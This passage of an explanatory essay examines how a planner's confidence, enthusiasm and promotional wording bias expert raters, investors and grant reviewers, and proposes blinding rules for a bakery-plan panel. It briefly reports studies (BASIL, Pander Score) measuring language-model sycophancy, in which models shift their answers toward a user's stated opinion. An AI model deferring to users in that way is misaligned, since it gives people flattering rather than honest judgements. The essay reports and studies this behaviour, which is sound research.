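An asking price can sway even people who value houses for a living. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had estate agents and students tour a house and appraise it, and varied the listing price they were given. In the first experiment, that price ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. The agents' average appraisal rose from $67,811 at the lowest listing price to $75,190 at the highest, and the students' rose from $63,571 to $72,196.

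Dividing each rise by the $18,000 difference between the listing prices gives an anchoring index of 0.41 for agents and 0.48 for students. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman cites the same figures in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) and adds that the students conceded that the listing price had influenced them, while the agents insisted that it had not.

Agents learn to value a house independently of the asking price, so admitting they had used it would have been embarrassing. They may have denied it out of professional pride as much as a lack of self-knowledge. Either way, an organiser cannot get a reliable answer by asking experts whether a stated verdict swayed them.

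*Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reported an index of 67% for agents and 86% for students. Both figures are higher than those from 1987, but the houses, markets and price ranges differed, so the increase doesn't show that agents have become more suggestible. It is safer to compare agents with students within each study. The agents' index was about 15% lower than the students' in the 1987 study and 22% lower in the 2019 study.

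The students' larger index doesn't necessarily mean that they made a larger mistake than the agents. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that the students had no idea what the house was worth and deliberately started from the list price. That is sensible if you know nothing else, because sellers don't usually pick prices at random. The agents had other knowledge to go on, so they had less reason to move so far toward it.

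Other research finds that expertise doesn't protect against anchoring. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) cites studies in which estate agents and people who know about cars anchored about as much as people without their expertise. One possible reason is that using one's knowledge takes effort. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that negotiators familiar with property often gave less weight to pricing information that was hard to process and relied on the seller's asking price. A panel member who has to work through the bakery's cash-flow forecast might likewise rely on the baker's own conclusion.

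### When a precise price puts experts off

Experts sometimes become suspicious of a very exact asking price. Ordinary buyers tend to find an exact price more persuasive than a round one, perhaps because they assume the seller worked it out carefully. But Loschelder and colleagues suspected that professional negotiators would find a price like €978,781.63 slightly ridiculous.

Researchers showed the details of a house to 223 estate agents, who had an average of 17 years' experience, and to 230 people from other occupations. The listing price was either €980,000 or a more exact figure close to it, with up to eight digits before any trailing zeros. Each extra digit raised the amount non-agents were willing to pay by about €30,000. Agents were willing to pay more as the price became moderately exact, but less as it became more exact than that. The curve the researchers fitted to the agents' answers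 implies that they would pay about €641,000 when the listing price was round, a peak of €724,000 when it had between four and five digits, and €616,000 when it had eight.

In this first experiment, and in a second one with jewellers and a diamond necklace, the difference in shape between the experts' and amateurs' curves fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level. A later experiment gives stronger evidence because it compared two groups who both knew about cars. Mechanics and car salespeople read about a year-old Peugeot and the owner's opening price, then stated the most they would pay.

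| Owner's opening price | Mechanics | Salespeople |
|---|---|---|
| €28,000 | €21,875 | €22,447 |
| €27,830 or €28,170 | €23,285 | €23,931 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37 | €23,586 | €20,929 |
| €27,837.63 or €28,162.37, with reasons | €24,222 | €23,350 |

The exact price put the salespeople off unless the owner explained that he had corrected an expert's appraisal for dealer inspections, a small scratch and long-distance use. Both groups of participants thought a seller who gave these reasons was more competent than one who quoted a similarly exact price without them. In every experiment whose results bear on the cause, how competent the seller seemed explained the effect better than the theory that exact prices make people adjust in smaller steps.

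*How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision*, a preregistered experiment with 400 estate agents, found the same drop in the anchor's effect whether the agents were negotiating over a house or a motor yacht. Apparently it was enough to know how people bargain, even without knowing the market. This is encouraging for panels whose members have read hundreds of plans but never run the kind of business they are rating.

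An over-exact price lost the advantage that an exact price had over a round one, but it may still have pulled the experts' offers towards it. Everyone in the experiments saw a price of some kind, so the results don't show what the experts would have offered without one.

### What a panel might do with a plan

None of these people rated a plan, so every prediction for the bakery panel is an extrapolation. The safest prediction is that experience would not make raters immune to a self-rating such as "I'd give this plan 9 out of 10". It is much harder to predict how far their scores would move. The managers gave self-ratings a weight of perhaps 0.05 to 0.09, while the estate agents' anchoring indices were 0.41 and 0.67. The managers' figures may be too low for a rater who has only a few pages to read and no quota, because the managers had known the employee for a year and had a quota to meet.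 The agents' figures may be too high, because the agents saw a price on the same scale they had to use and had good reason to think that asking prices usually carry some information.

Judging by the student experiments, weak plans should gain most from a planner's confidence. If so, β varies between plans, and confidence makes good and bad plans look more alike. Suppose a confident remark adds 1 point to a plan that deserves a 3 and 0.2 points to one that deserves an 8. The panel would score them 4.0 and 8.2, a difference of 4.2 points instead of 5. An adviser who overpraised the weak plan would also look less mistaken than he was, and overpraising weak plans could do the most harm.

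To test this, researchers would have to show raters both weak and strong plans, each with a high self-rating, a low one or none. If a low self-rating lowers the strong plan's scores, raters are probably averaging the planner's view into their own. If it doesn't, but a high self-rating still raises the weak plan's scores, it becomes more likely that raters are reluctant to disappoint the planner.

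The precision experiments suggest that raters may also give lower ratings to a planner who claims too much. A first-year sales forecast of €183,412.67 might make the baker look naive to someone who has read many forecasts, and "it cannot possibly fail" might do the same. A test that compares only a neutral version with a confident one could miss this, because its result would depend on how extreme the confident version was. Researchers would need at least one version in between, and they should keep the planner's reasons the same in every version, since the car salespeople accepted an implausibly exact price once the owner had explained it.

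## What enthusiasm and framing do to investors and reviewers

The baker could leave out any verdict on her plan and still make her hopes obvious. She might present it in an eager voice, or call it a unique chance to bring innovative bread to the district, though neither would give the panel any facts about the bakery. Investors and grant reviewers often meet this kind of enthusiasm, and studies of how they respond to it have had contradictory results.

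In *Entrepreneur Passion and Preparedness in Business Plan Presentations*, Chen, Yao and Kotha (2009) studied what persuades venture capitalists to fund a business. In both a laboratory experiment and a field study, they found that preparedness made funding more likely but passion did not. Pollack, Rutherford and Nagy studied pitches on television shows and found a similar result for preparedness. According to Virginia Commonwealth University (2012), founders who knew their material well gained credibility and received more funding.

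Other researchers found that enthusiasm can help founders win over investors. Hu and Ma's *Persuading Investors* reports that startup accelerators, which invest small sums in very young firms, were more likely to fund founders with cheerful application videos. In an experiment described in *Founder passion, neural engagement and informal investor interest in startup pitches*, by Shane, Drover and colleagues, people were more interested in a business when an actor pitched it energetically. In 12 studies by Chia-Jung Tsay, participants tried to guess the winners of pitch competitions from different kinds of recording. Those who saw silent video guessed best, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *The Key to Attracting Venture Capitalists*. *The Art of Startup Pitches*, by Nyilasy, Yi and colleagues, summarises their 2025 study of more than 5,300 ventures, in which passion helped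 founders with strong credentials but could hurt founders without them.

Only some of these researchers controlled how enthusiastic the founder was, and few of them measured real investments.

| Study | Was enthusiasm randomised? | Whose judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Experiment in the laboratory, observation in the field | Venture capitalists | Decisions to fund |
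| Hu and Ma, accelerators | No | Five accelerators | Money |
| Hu and Ma, classroom | No, but chance decided who saw which video | 102 master's students | Estimated odds and make-believe investments |
| Shane and colleagues | Yes | 15 people who were not professional investors | Attention and stated interest |
| Tsay | No, only the kind of recording varied | Competition judges, whose choices participants guessed | Winning a round |
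| Nyilasy and colleagues | No | Investors | Money |

### One script, two deliveries

Of these studies, the experiment by Shane and colleagues best isolates the effect of delivery. Ten actors each learned a one-minute pitch based on a real business idea and recorded it twice, once with high energy and once with low. Each participant watched five lively pitches and five flat ones inside a brain scanner, in random order, and never saw both versions of the same pitch. Their stated interest in investing was 26% higher for the lively versions.

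This is thin evidence for a claim about investors. The 147 ratings came from 15 people, mostly around 30 years old, who put no money at risk. Shane nevertheless told his university's news service that heightened engagement makes investors "more likely to write a check" (Case Western Reserve University, *Study*, 2019).

Separate raters gave the flat versions an average of 1.56 out of 7 on features such as smiling, gestures and overall enthusiasm, and the lively ones 5.6. No version had an ordinary delivery, so the 26% could be a reward for energy or a penalty for dull delivery. If anything, it corresponds to 2β in the rating model, since it compares two extremes.

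One explanation for the effect is that investors ignore most of what founders tell them, and a lively founder is more likely to get their attention. Shane and colleagues used the scanner to test this. They measured how closely different people's brain activity matched while they watched the same video, which neuroscientists use as a sign that the video has absorbed them. This measure was 39% higher for the lively pitches, but the part of the effect that seemed to come from attention was not statistically significant.

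If enthusiasm sways raters by holding their attention, it should matter less to a panel whose members have agreed to read the whole plan. Closer attention could also hurt a bad plan, because raters may find more wrong with it.

### Cheerful videos and real money

Hu and Ma had far more data, and their outcome was actual investment decisions. They collected 1,139 application videos, typically one to three minutes long, for five large American accelerators. Each accelerator offered successful applicants a standard sum, between $20,000 and $150,000 depending on the accelerator and year, so the decision was yes or no. They used software to score the founders' faces, voices and words, then combined the scores into one index of positivity.

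The accelerators funded 8.5% of applicants overall, including 12.3% of those whose videos were in the most positive fifth and 6.1% of those in the least positive fifth. Applicants whose videos were one standard deviation more positive were about 3 percentage points more likely to get funding.

The index largely measures voice. It correlated at 0.91 with vocal excitement and 0.88 with a pleasant tone, but only 0.08 with smiling and 0.06 with warm words. Smiling was separately associated with funding. Hu described this to UBC Sauder as a roughly 15% higher chance of investment for ten more seconds of smiling in a one-minute video, which is a little over one percentage point on a base of 8.5%. His wording also suggests that any founder could benefit by smiling more, but the study only observed smiles, so it cannot establish that.

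Founders may be more cheerful because their companies are better. Hu and Ma adjusted for the founders' education, work history and experience with startups, and the association barely changed. They also found that unmeasured differences would make the association indistinguishable from zero only if they mattered twice as much as the measured ones and the two together explained every funding decision. This is limited reassurance, because the measured characteristics come from founders' CVs and don't describe the business idea, which is what a panel has to rate.

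#### What happened to the funded companies

Hu and Ma give another argument that investors are biased, and it does not require measuring every aspect of a plan's quality. Suppose an investor funds every plan to which she gives at least 7 points, and a cheerful pitch adds 1 point to her score. She then funds dull founders whose plans are worth at least 7 and cheerful founders whose plans are worth at least 6. If plans worth 6, 7, 8 and 9 are equally common in both groups, the plans she funds are worth 8 on average for dull founders and 7.5 for cheerful ones. Bias in favour of cheerfulness would therefore lead to worse results among the cheerful founders she funds than among the dull ones.

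Hu and Ma found that, among funded companies, those with more positive pitches had slower staff growth, were less likely to raise further venture capital and were less likely to still have a working website. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors use positivity to pick better companies.

This doesn't prove bias, though. If the cheerful founders had only plans worth 7 and 8 to begin with, an unbiased investor would fund them all, and their average would again be 7.5. Hu and Ma acknowledge that their interpretation depends on assumptions about how quality varies within each group. Most of the companies were also too young for them to study stock-market listings and buyouts, and a few enormous successes can matter more to an investor than many small failures.

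Positivity seemed to matter about nine times as much for all-female teams as for all-male ones. An estimate that large needs replication before anyone relies on it, but it suggests that β may depend on who the planner is. In Hong Kong, a client's confidence also seemed to affect the advice given to women more than the advice given to men, although that difference was just as uncertain.

#### Did the students believe it or just enjoy it?

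In the classroom experiment, master's students who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance each watched ten videos from a pool of 62. They estimated each company's odds and decided whether to invest, and they earned course points for choosing companies that had done well. The researchers randomised which videos each student watched but not how the pitches were delivered, so the more cheerful pitches could also have had better plans.

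Students rated a company's chance of survival 2 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in the positivity of its pitch. Companies with more positive pitches actually survived less often. Among companies they gave the same odds of survival, students were also more willing to invest in those with more positive pitches. Hu and Ma attribute 82% of the bias to mistaken beliefs and 18% to a preference for positive pitches.

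The 82% is based on a 13.7-point gap between belief and reality. Cheerfulness moved the students' estimates by only 2 of those points. The other 11.7 are the cheerful companies' poor survival, which the students failed to foresee, so the 82% is not the share of cheerfulness's effect that came from changed beliefs. Using only the 2 points in Hu and Ma's calculation gives 0.020 × 2.208 = 0.044 for beliefs, against 0.067 for taste, so beliefs would account for about 40% of the effect. This share is more relevant to a panel, because β measures how far a remark or a tone of voice moves a score. It is also a hint that raters may be more easily influenced when asked "would you back this?" than when asked "how likely is this to work?"

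### Why the findings might disagree

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as passion. Chen and colleagues defined it as an intense feeling that also shows in how a founder thinks and behaves. Cardon, Mitteness and Sudek separated enthusiasm, preparedness and commitment. In real pitches these probably go together, since founders who love their business have usually worked out its finances. If a study measures only enthusiasm, some of the effect it finds may therefore come from preparation. Shane and colleagues avoided this by keeping the script the same, although a flat delivery can itself look unprepared.

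Earlier experiments on passion gave mixed results. Shane and colleagues note that those experiments conveyed passion in writing, randomised less thoroughly, looked only at professional investors or studied choices other than investing. Investors' experience alone doesn't explain the mixed results, because accelerators are also professional investors and still favoured cheerful founders.

The results from Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that passion may help founders who have patents, money and experience but make others sound as if they are compensating. A study that mixes both kinds of founder could then find an average effect near zero, just as an average β can hide raters who react in opposite directions.

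Their pattern seems to contradict the student appraisal experiments, in which poor work gained most from a high self-rating. Both may be right, because a venture with few credentials can still have a good plan, so it isn't equivalent to poor typing. Investors, unlike the student raters, also lose money if they fall for empty enthusiasm.

### Promotional words in grant applications

A written grant application can convey enthusiasm only through its wording. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) counted uses of 139 promotional words, such as "unique" and "revolutionary", in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder. They also counted them in 3,210 applications from researchers at one American university to two public funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

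A typical Danish application contained one promotional word in every hundred. Having two per hundred instead was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's age, sex and record, the writing style and the amount requested. For a typical application, this corresponds to an increase in the estimated chance of funding from 14.8% to about 20%. The association was somewhat weaker for American applications, at about 34% higher odds. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, a 2024 research letter on more than 11,000 biomedical applications, reports that promotional language can be associated with over 50% higher odds, and calls for research that can identify the cause.

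Nobody randomised the words in these applications, and scientists with unusual projects have more reason to call them unique. Peng and colleagues found that applications with more promotional words were more novel, measured by how unusually they combined earlier research. But this kind of novelty can't explain the extra funding, because more novel applications to the Danish foundation were no more likely to get funded. Some other merit might explain it, such as a clearer idea of why the project matters.

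The later results were the opposite of those for the accelerators. Funded projects whose applications used more promotional words led to papers in more frequently cited journals. The predicted average impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's articles, was 6.9 for applications with 1% promotional words and 8.6 for those with 2%. If promotional words had led reviewers to fund weaker projects, one would expect the impact factor to fall as the share of those words rose.

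Journal editors may like the same words. The title of a 2025 study states its main finding: *Scientific publications that use promotional language in the abstract receive more citations*. A scientist who calls her application groundbreaking will probably describe her paper that way too, so a high impact factor could mean that she impressed both grant reviewers and journal editors with the same language. The accelerator results are less open to this objection, because cheerful founders' charm should also have helped them with later investors, yet their companies did worse.

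Peng and colleagues also altered the wording in a computer experiment, which suggested that promotional words may make a more positive impression. A test of whether such words sway human reviewers would have to give them the same application with either promotional or neutral wording, chosen at random. Panel organisers can produce the neutral version by altering the wording as Peng and colleagues did.

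### A blinded score beside a swayed one

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, did randomise the framing, but of a language model rather than a plan. They asked 162 online workers to do three tasks with a model's help: recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job and invent funny acronyms. Each worker first read a page giving a model's name, release date and ability scores. The researchers randomly assigned which of six models each worker used and which model from the same family the page described. A third of the workers therefore read an accurate description of their model, a third read about a stronger model and a third about a weaker one.

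Before using the model, workers given a flattering description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those given an unflattering one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. For usefulness and ease of use, the first group averaged 4.21 out of 5 and the second 3.96, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. After the workers had used the model for three tasks, the gap was smaller but had not disappeared.

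GPT-5, one of the six models that workers used, scored the finished work without being told which description the worker had read or which model the worker had used. Each step up in the real capability of the worker's model raised these scores by 0.44 standard deviations. Moving from an unflattering description to an accurate one, or from an accurate one to a flattering one, raised them by 0.14, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

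A blinded score can separate framing from performance. A favourable description might have led people to do better work, perhaps by making them try harder, so a higher rating would have been partly deserved. Someone who scores the work without reading the description can detect that improvement without being swayed by the framing. For the bakery, one could compare the scores of raters who watched the baker's pitch with those of raters who read only the facts of her plan.

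The separation in the experiment is less complete than it sounds. Calculated from the p-value, the plausible range for the effect of framing on quality is about −0.1 to 0.4 standard deviations, and the upper end is nearly as large as a real step in capability. In addition, the workers rated the model, while GPT-5 rated what they had made with it. A stricter test would have two groups of raters score the same work and show the description to only one group.

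Human raters checked GPT-5's scores on 54 submissions for each task. They too were blind to the description and the model. They agreed with each other only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.298 between two raters. Agreement was highest for the picture (0.387), which they could compare with a target, and lower for the job message (0.280) and the acronyms (0.226). GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.301 with the raters' average, about the same as the correlation between two raters.

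The raters evidently still disagreed when blinded, so much that a modest effect of framing on the quality of the work would have been hard to detect. A business plan has no target picture to compare it with either, so a blinded panel could disagree in much the same way.

### Live pitches, videos and text

Text keeps the planner's choice of words but removes her voice, face and gestures. Hu and Ma could partly predict funding from one random second of video, although the full video predicted it better. Tsay's participants were best at guessing the original judges' choices when they had no sound and no information about the pitch, which suggests that those choices depended heavily on what the judges saw.

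Investors watching a pitch see the founder's sex and looks as well as their enthusiasm. *Investors prefer entrepreneurial ventures pitched by attractive men* reports that sex and looks made a difference in three American pitch competitions and two experiments. In Hu and Ma's videos, beauty had about the same association with funding as smiling. Removing the video removes all these influences, including any the organiser hasn't thought of.

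A live meeting can also work against a planner. In an article reprinted by Florida International University (FIU, 2017), the researcher Lakshmi Balachandra says that when she worked for two venture capital firms, she saw investors get excited about a written plan and then lose all interest after the founder pitched it. Some of those investors may have reacted to a dull performance, and others to a bad answer to a good question. Having raters read the plan instead removes the performance, but they also miss the founder's answers unless somebody writes them down.

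Live and video pitches probably carry more of this influence than text, because they contain nearly everything the text does and more. But none of these researchers measured β for the same plan in both forms, so the size of the difference is unknown. The grant studies also suggest that text may have the same problem.

As with self-ratings, an organiser can't conclude that her panel is biased just because it gives its best scores to the most cheerful planners. Murnieks, Cardon and colleagues cite research in which passion was associated with actual persistence, which could make a plan more likely to succeed. She also can't conclude that the panel is fair if cheerful and gloomy planners score the same on average, since the gloomy ones might have had better plans and lost points for their manner. To tell these possibilities apart, she would need different raters to judge the same plan with different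 deliveries.

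## Deciding what raters should not see

Hiding the planner's opinion could make ratings worse. The baker's certainty may reflect things she knows but left out of her plan, and it might keep her going through a bad first winter that would lead a less confident owner to close. If so, a rater who can't see her certainty would be missing evidence about the bakery.

The objection is partly right, because even poor evidence improves an estimate if it is given the right weight. The case for blinding therefore depends on how much weight a planner's confidence deserves and how much raters give it.

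### How much weight confidence deserves

Suppose, using invented figures, that the soundness of plans has a standard deviation of 2 points on the ten-point scale. An expert who reads a plan typically misjudges it by 1.5 points. The planner also rates her own plan, and an analyst subtracts the average amount by which planners overrate their plans. The corrected rating is still typically off by 4 points, because some planners are far more optimistic than others.

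If these errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best estimate weights each source by one over its squared error. The weight on confidence is

(1/16) / (1/4 + 1/2.25 + 1/16) ≈ 0.08

The expert's reading of the plan gets a weight of 0.59, the average score of such plans gets 0.33, and the planner's stated confidence gets the remaining 0.08. Three extra points of confidence therefore justify raising the rating by about 0.25 points. An expert who raises it by a full point gives confidence about four times the weight it should have.

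With these figures, the best estimate has a typical error of 1.20 points if it ignores confidence and 1.15 if it uses confidence correctly. The expert who overweights confidence fourfold has an error of 1.55, so she would have done better not to see it. Seeing confidence stops helping at exactly twice the correct weight, because squared error grows equally fast on either side of the optimum. Here, it helps only raters who would move their estimate by less than half a point for three points of the baker's confidence.

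The answer changes if the planner is well calibrated, meaning that her confidence closely follows how sound her plans are. A blinded rating has an error of 1.20 in every row below.

| Error of the planner's corrected confidence | Correct weight | Change justified by 3 extra points | Rating error with the correct weight | Rating error if the expert moves by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 1.55 |
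| 3 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| 1.5 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

If a planner judged her own plan as accurately as the expert does, the expert would be justified in moving his rating by more than a point in response to her view, and hiding that view would be a real loss. But an organiser would need a track record to recognise such a planner, and few people have opened enough bakeries to have one.

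The formula probably gives confidence too much weight, since it assumes that the planner's and expert's mistakes are unrelated. An over-optimistic sales table in the baker's plan may mislead them both. Confidence also matters less to a panel than to a single expert. If nine experts made independent errors, their average rating would be off by only 0.5 points, and three extra points of confidence would justify a change of 0.04. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the right figure for a panel is between 0.04 and 0.25.

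The experiments on managers and estate agents suggest very different weights for raters. The managers put perhaps 0.05 to 0.09 on self-ratings, close to the ideal in this example, so blinding would have made their ratings slightly less accurate. But a rater who gave the baker's confidence a weight of 0.41, the lower of the estate agents' two anchoring indices, would have an error of 1.8. An organiser who doesn't know which group her panel resembles should still prefer blinding, because on these figures it would add at most 0.05 points to the error and could remove 0.6.

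### How well planners judge their own chances

The 4-point figure is invented, but there is evidence that planners' confidence is a poor guide. A third of the new owners whom Cooper and colleagues surveyed gave themselves 10 out of 10, so even correcting perfectly for average optimism would leave all of those owners with the same score.

Scientists get more practice than bakers at guessing how experts will judge their work. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, asked people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a large machine-learning conference, for the probability that each paper would be accepted, and told them that about 21% of papers had been accepted in recent years. The median forecast was 70%, but the conference accepted only 25.8% of papers. Nobody involved in the review would see the forecasts,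 so the people making them had no reason to exaggerate.

Forecasts of up to 35% matched the real acceptance rates quite well, but forecasts above 35% were unrelated to them. Acceptance decisions are partly luck, which limits how well anyone could forecast them. Still, this suggests that a planner's doubt may deserve more weight than her confidence, and a formula that uses one weight for both can't account for that.

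Greater confidence may even be a sign of a weaker plan. In *Curb your enthusiasm*, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2019) compared business owners by how optimistic they had been while still employees. The more optimistic half earned about 30% less from their businesses, after the researchers adjusted for earlier pay. They attribute this gap to mistaken expectations, which lead people to start businesses they should not have started. A person needs more optimism to leave a job for a weak plan than for an excellent one.

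The same selection may affect who brings a plan to a panel. *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)* (2026) finds that, across countries, entrepreneurship correlates more with people's belief in their own ability to start a business than with their appetite for risk. This offers some support, but the evidence is only correlational, and general optimism is broader than confidence in one plan. If the selection is strong enough, though, a planner's confidence should count against the plan.

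### Telling evidence from deference

In the main example, a quarter of the expert's one-point move was a reasonable response to evidence and the rest was deference. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) drew this distinction for language models in *BASIL*. They argue that a user's opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing one isn't necessarily sycophantic.

They asked models for probabilities in three settings: with no opinion in the question, with an opinion attributed to a named third person, and with the same opinion attributed to the user. The questions were about how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, and whether a culture would accept it. The shift between the first two settings measures the effect of including an opinion, and any further shift in the third measures the added effect of attributing it to the user.

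The results differed a lot between models. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the average shifts would move a 50% estimate to 58% when a third person held the opinion and to 60% when the user did. For a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2, they would move it to 48% and 63%, so nearly all of that model's response was to the user holding the opinion. Both models are old, but the method does not depend on them.

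The method needs one change for the bakery. In these experiments, the third person knew as much about the question as the user did, but the baker knows more about her plan than a stranger does, so raters could reasonably give her remark more weight. A fairer comparison would attribute the remark to someone who knows the shop equally well but has no stake in it, such as a friend who helped with the research.

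Atwell and colleagues also tested whether each model's final probability followed from its own earlier answers by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief. This needs no knowledge of the truth, so it could work for a plan. Suppose a rater gives the bakery a 50% chance. She thinks 40% of planners who succeed would have called themselves certain beforehand, and 30% of those who fail. After hearing that the baker is certain, her estimate should be

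(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 57%

If she says 70%, she has gone further than her own figures justify. But a rater can also reach the right answer for a bad reason. When a model had underweighted the evidence, sycophancy often moved its answer closer to the Bayesian one by accident. A harsh rater who is easily impressed by confidence could look accurate in the same way.

A study can keep evidence out of the user's opinion instead of controlling for it. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote messages that varied in how strongly the user seemed to believe a claim, and dropped any message that introduced new evidence. They measured how far the belief expressed in a model's answer moved with the user's, on a log-odds scale. Among leading models in August 2026, the belief in the answers moved 1% to 28% as far as the user's in ordinary conversation, and 17% to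 70% as far when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted.

An organiser can make a similar separation in the baker's plan, except that she wants to keep the evidence and drop the opinion.

### A rule for sorting the plan

A line describes the plan and should stay if a second baker with the same skills, money, lease and goals, who doubts that the bakery will work, could truthfully write it. Otherwise, it contains a stated view and should go. This test can miss lines that say what answer the baker hopes for, because a doubter may also want to hear yes. Those lines should go too, because they have no bearing on whether the bakery succeeds.

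| Line in the baker's plan | What to do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm certain this will work." | Remove | It is a verdict on the plan |
| "I hope you'll agree that I should resign." | Remove | It is a hoped-for answer |
| "I baked for a hotel for six years." | Keep | Her skills affect how well she can carry out the plan |
| "I have €60,000 in savings." | Keep | Savings determine how long she can survive losses |
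| "I've signed a five-year lease at €1,500 a month." | Keep | The lease fixes a cost and limits her options |
| "I want to earn €2,500 a month by the third year." | Keep | This defines success |
| "I can afford to lose €40,000 but not my flat." | Keep | This defines acceptable risk |
| "I'll sell €180,000 worth of bread in the first year." | Recast as her assumption | It mixes a verdict with a figure that raters need |

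Raters must still see the planner's goals and risk tolerance, because they can't judge whether the plan is sound without them. If raters don't know that the planner would be happy with €2,500 a month, they will judge the plan against their own goals, and a rater may fail it because the business will never grow into a chain.

A forecast of €180,000 in revenue fails the test because the doubting baker would not predict it. But she could write that the plan assumes 120 customers a day, each spending €5, on 300 days a year. These assumptions give the same €180,000, and raters can compare them with the number of people who pass the shop. The revenue figure may still anchor raters, but they can't judge the cash flow without it.

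The baker may be confident because of something she knows but left out of the plan, so the organiser should ask her why she is certain before removing "I'm certain". If she knows that the only other bakery nearby will close in June, that belongs in the plan, where raters can weigh it directly. If she can't give a reason, her certainty may still have some basis, but raters couldn't tell it from ordinary optimism.

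### Lines that are hard to sort

"I will never give up" sounds like a fact about how the baker will carry out her plan, and persistence can help a young business survive. It can also cost her her savings if she keeps paying the rent long after she should have closed. Persistence might make the plan both more likely to reach its goal and riskier. The sentence is also easy to write before anything has gone wrong.

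The organiser should remove her promise to persist and ask for the facts behind it, such as a stopping rule (closing when savings fall to €20,000) or past conduct (finishing an apprenticeship while working nights). Raters can learn more about her persistence from these facts than from a promise, and the doubting baker could have written them too.

The signed lease poses the opposite problem, because it is plainly a fact but also shows that she believes in the bakery. Raters still need to see it, since it commits her to €90,000 of rent over five years, more than her savings, and changes what happens if she backs out. Blinding can't hide everything a planner's actions imply, because raters who didn't see her commitments would be judging a different plan.

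The organiser should also remove other people's verdicts on the plan, such as "My accountant says the plan is sound", because raters can mistake them for facts. Most of GPT-4o mini's response in the BASIL experiment was to third parties' opinions, so removing only the planner's own verdicts could leave much of the influence in place. Raters should still see what the accountant checked. They also need to know the amount and terms of any bank loan, even though a loan implies approval.

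Raters should not see the planner's doubts either, even though the NeurIPS forecasts suggest that doubts are more informative than confidence. If the baker writes that she is worried about the supermarket's plan for a bread counter, raters should see the plan but not her worry. "I don't mind taking risks" is easy to mistake for risk tolerance, but if people start businesses mainly because they believe in themselves, it may only mean that she sees few risks. Asking how much money she could afford to lose avoids the ambiguity.

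### Collecting confidence separately

An organiser who thinks the baker's confidence is informative can collect it without showing it to raters. The baker scores her own plan on a separate form, the raters score the blinded plan, and an analyst combines the scores afterwards. Her confidence then gets a weight that someone has chosen openly, instead of whatever weight each rater happens to give it.

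With the figures from the main example, suppose plans average 5 points, an expert's reading is 6 and the baker gives herself a 10. If planners overrate their plans by 3 points on average, her corrected score is 7. The best estimate is 5.64 without her score and 5.75 with it. To use this method, the analyst would need to estimate the weight from earlier plans with known results, but such plans are scarce.

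Asking planners to rank several of their own plans avoids part of this problem, since a planner who overrates all the plans equally can still rank them correctly. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment*, tested this at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Just after the submission deadline, they asked authors with more than one paper to rank their papers by quality, and received rankings of 2,592 papers from 1,342 authors. Reviewers scored the papers without seeing the rankings, and the rankings did not affect the conference's decisions.

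The researchers then adjusted the scores with a method called the Isotonic Mechanism. It finds the scores closest to the reviewers' scores that agree with the author's order:

minimise Σ(rᵢ − yᵢ)², with the adjusted scores r in the author's order

Suppose reviewers give four papers scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third paper above the second. The adjustment replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The total is still 22, so an author can move points between her own papers but cannot raise all their scores by being enthusiastic.

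Nobody knows the true quality of a paper, so Su and colleagues chose one review of each paper at random and used the average of its other reviews as the target. Adjusting the score from the chosen review reduced the average squared error from 2.57 to between 1.97 and 2.07 (19 to 23%), depending on how they combined co-authors' rankings. *Isotonic Mechanism for Exponential Family Estimation in Machine Learning Peer Review* (2023) reports that adjusted scores also did better on data from the same experiment when the target was the scores of confident reviewers.

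Some of this improvement may not come from authors' knowledge, because the method often replaces two noisy scores with their average, which reduces noise even if the ranking is arbitrary. The rankings did contain some information, since reviewers gave an average of 4.80 to the papers that authors ranked highest and 4.50 to those they ranked lowest. But in 42% of cases, the lowest-ranked paper scored at least as well as the highest-ranked one.

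Later citations are stronger evidence that authors know something reviewers don't. A follow-up study, *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025), found that authors' top-ranked papers received about 20 citations on average over 16 months, twice as many as their bottom-ranked ones. The rankings also predicted citations better than review scores did. Authors may promote their favourites more, which could explain part of the citation gap. The result held after the researchers accounted for self-citations and for when authors posted their papers online, but the effects of talks and publicity are harder to rule out.

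Together with the NeurIPS forecasts, this suggests that people judge the order of their own projects better than their chances of success. But the baker has only one plan, and the ICML method changes nothing for an author with a single paper. If the panel also scored a market stall and a part-time delivery service, she could rank the bakery against them. She would have to rank the three by how likely each is to reach her goal, because her favourite may not be the most likely.

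#### When the ranking counts

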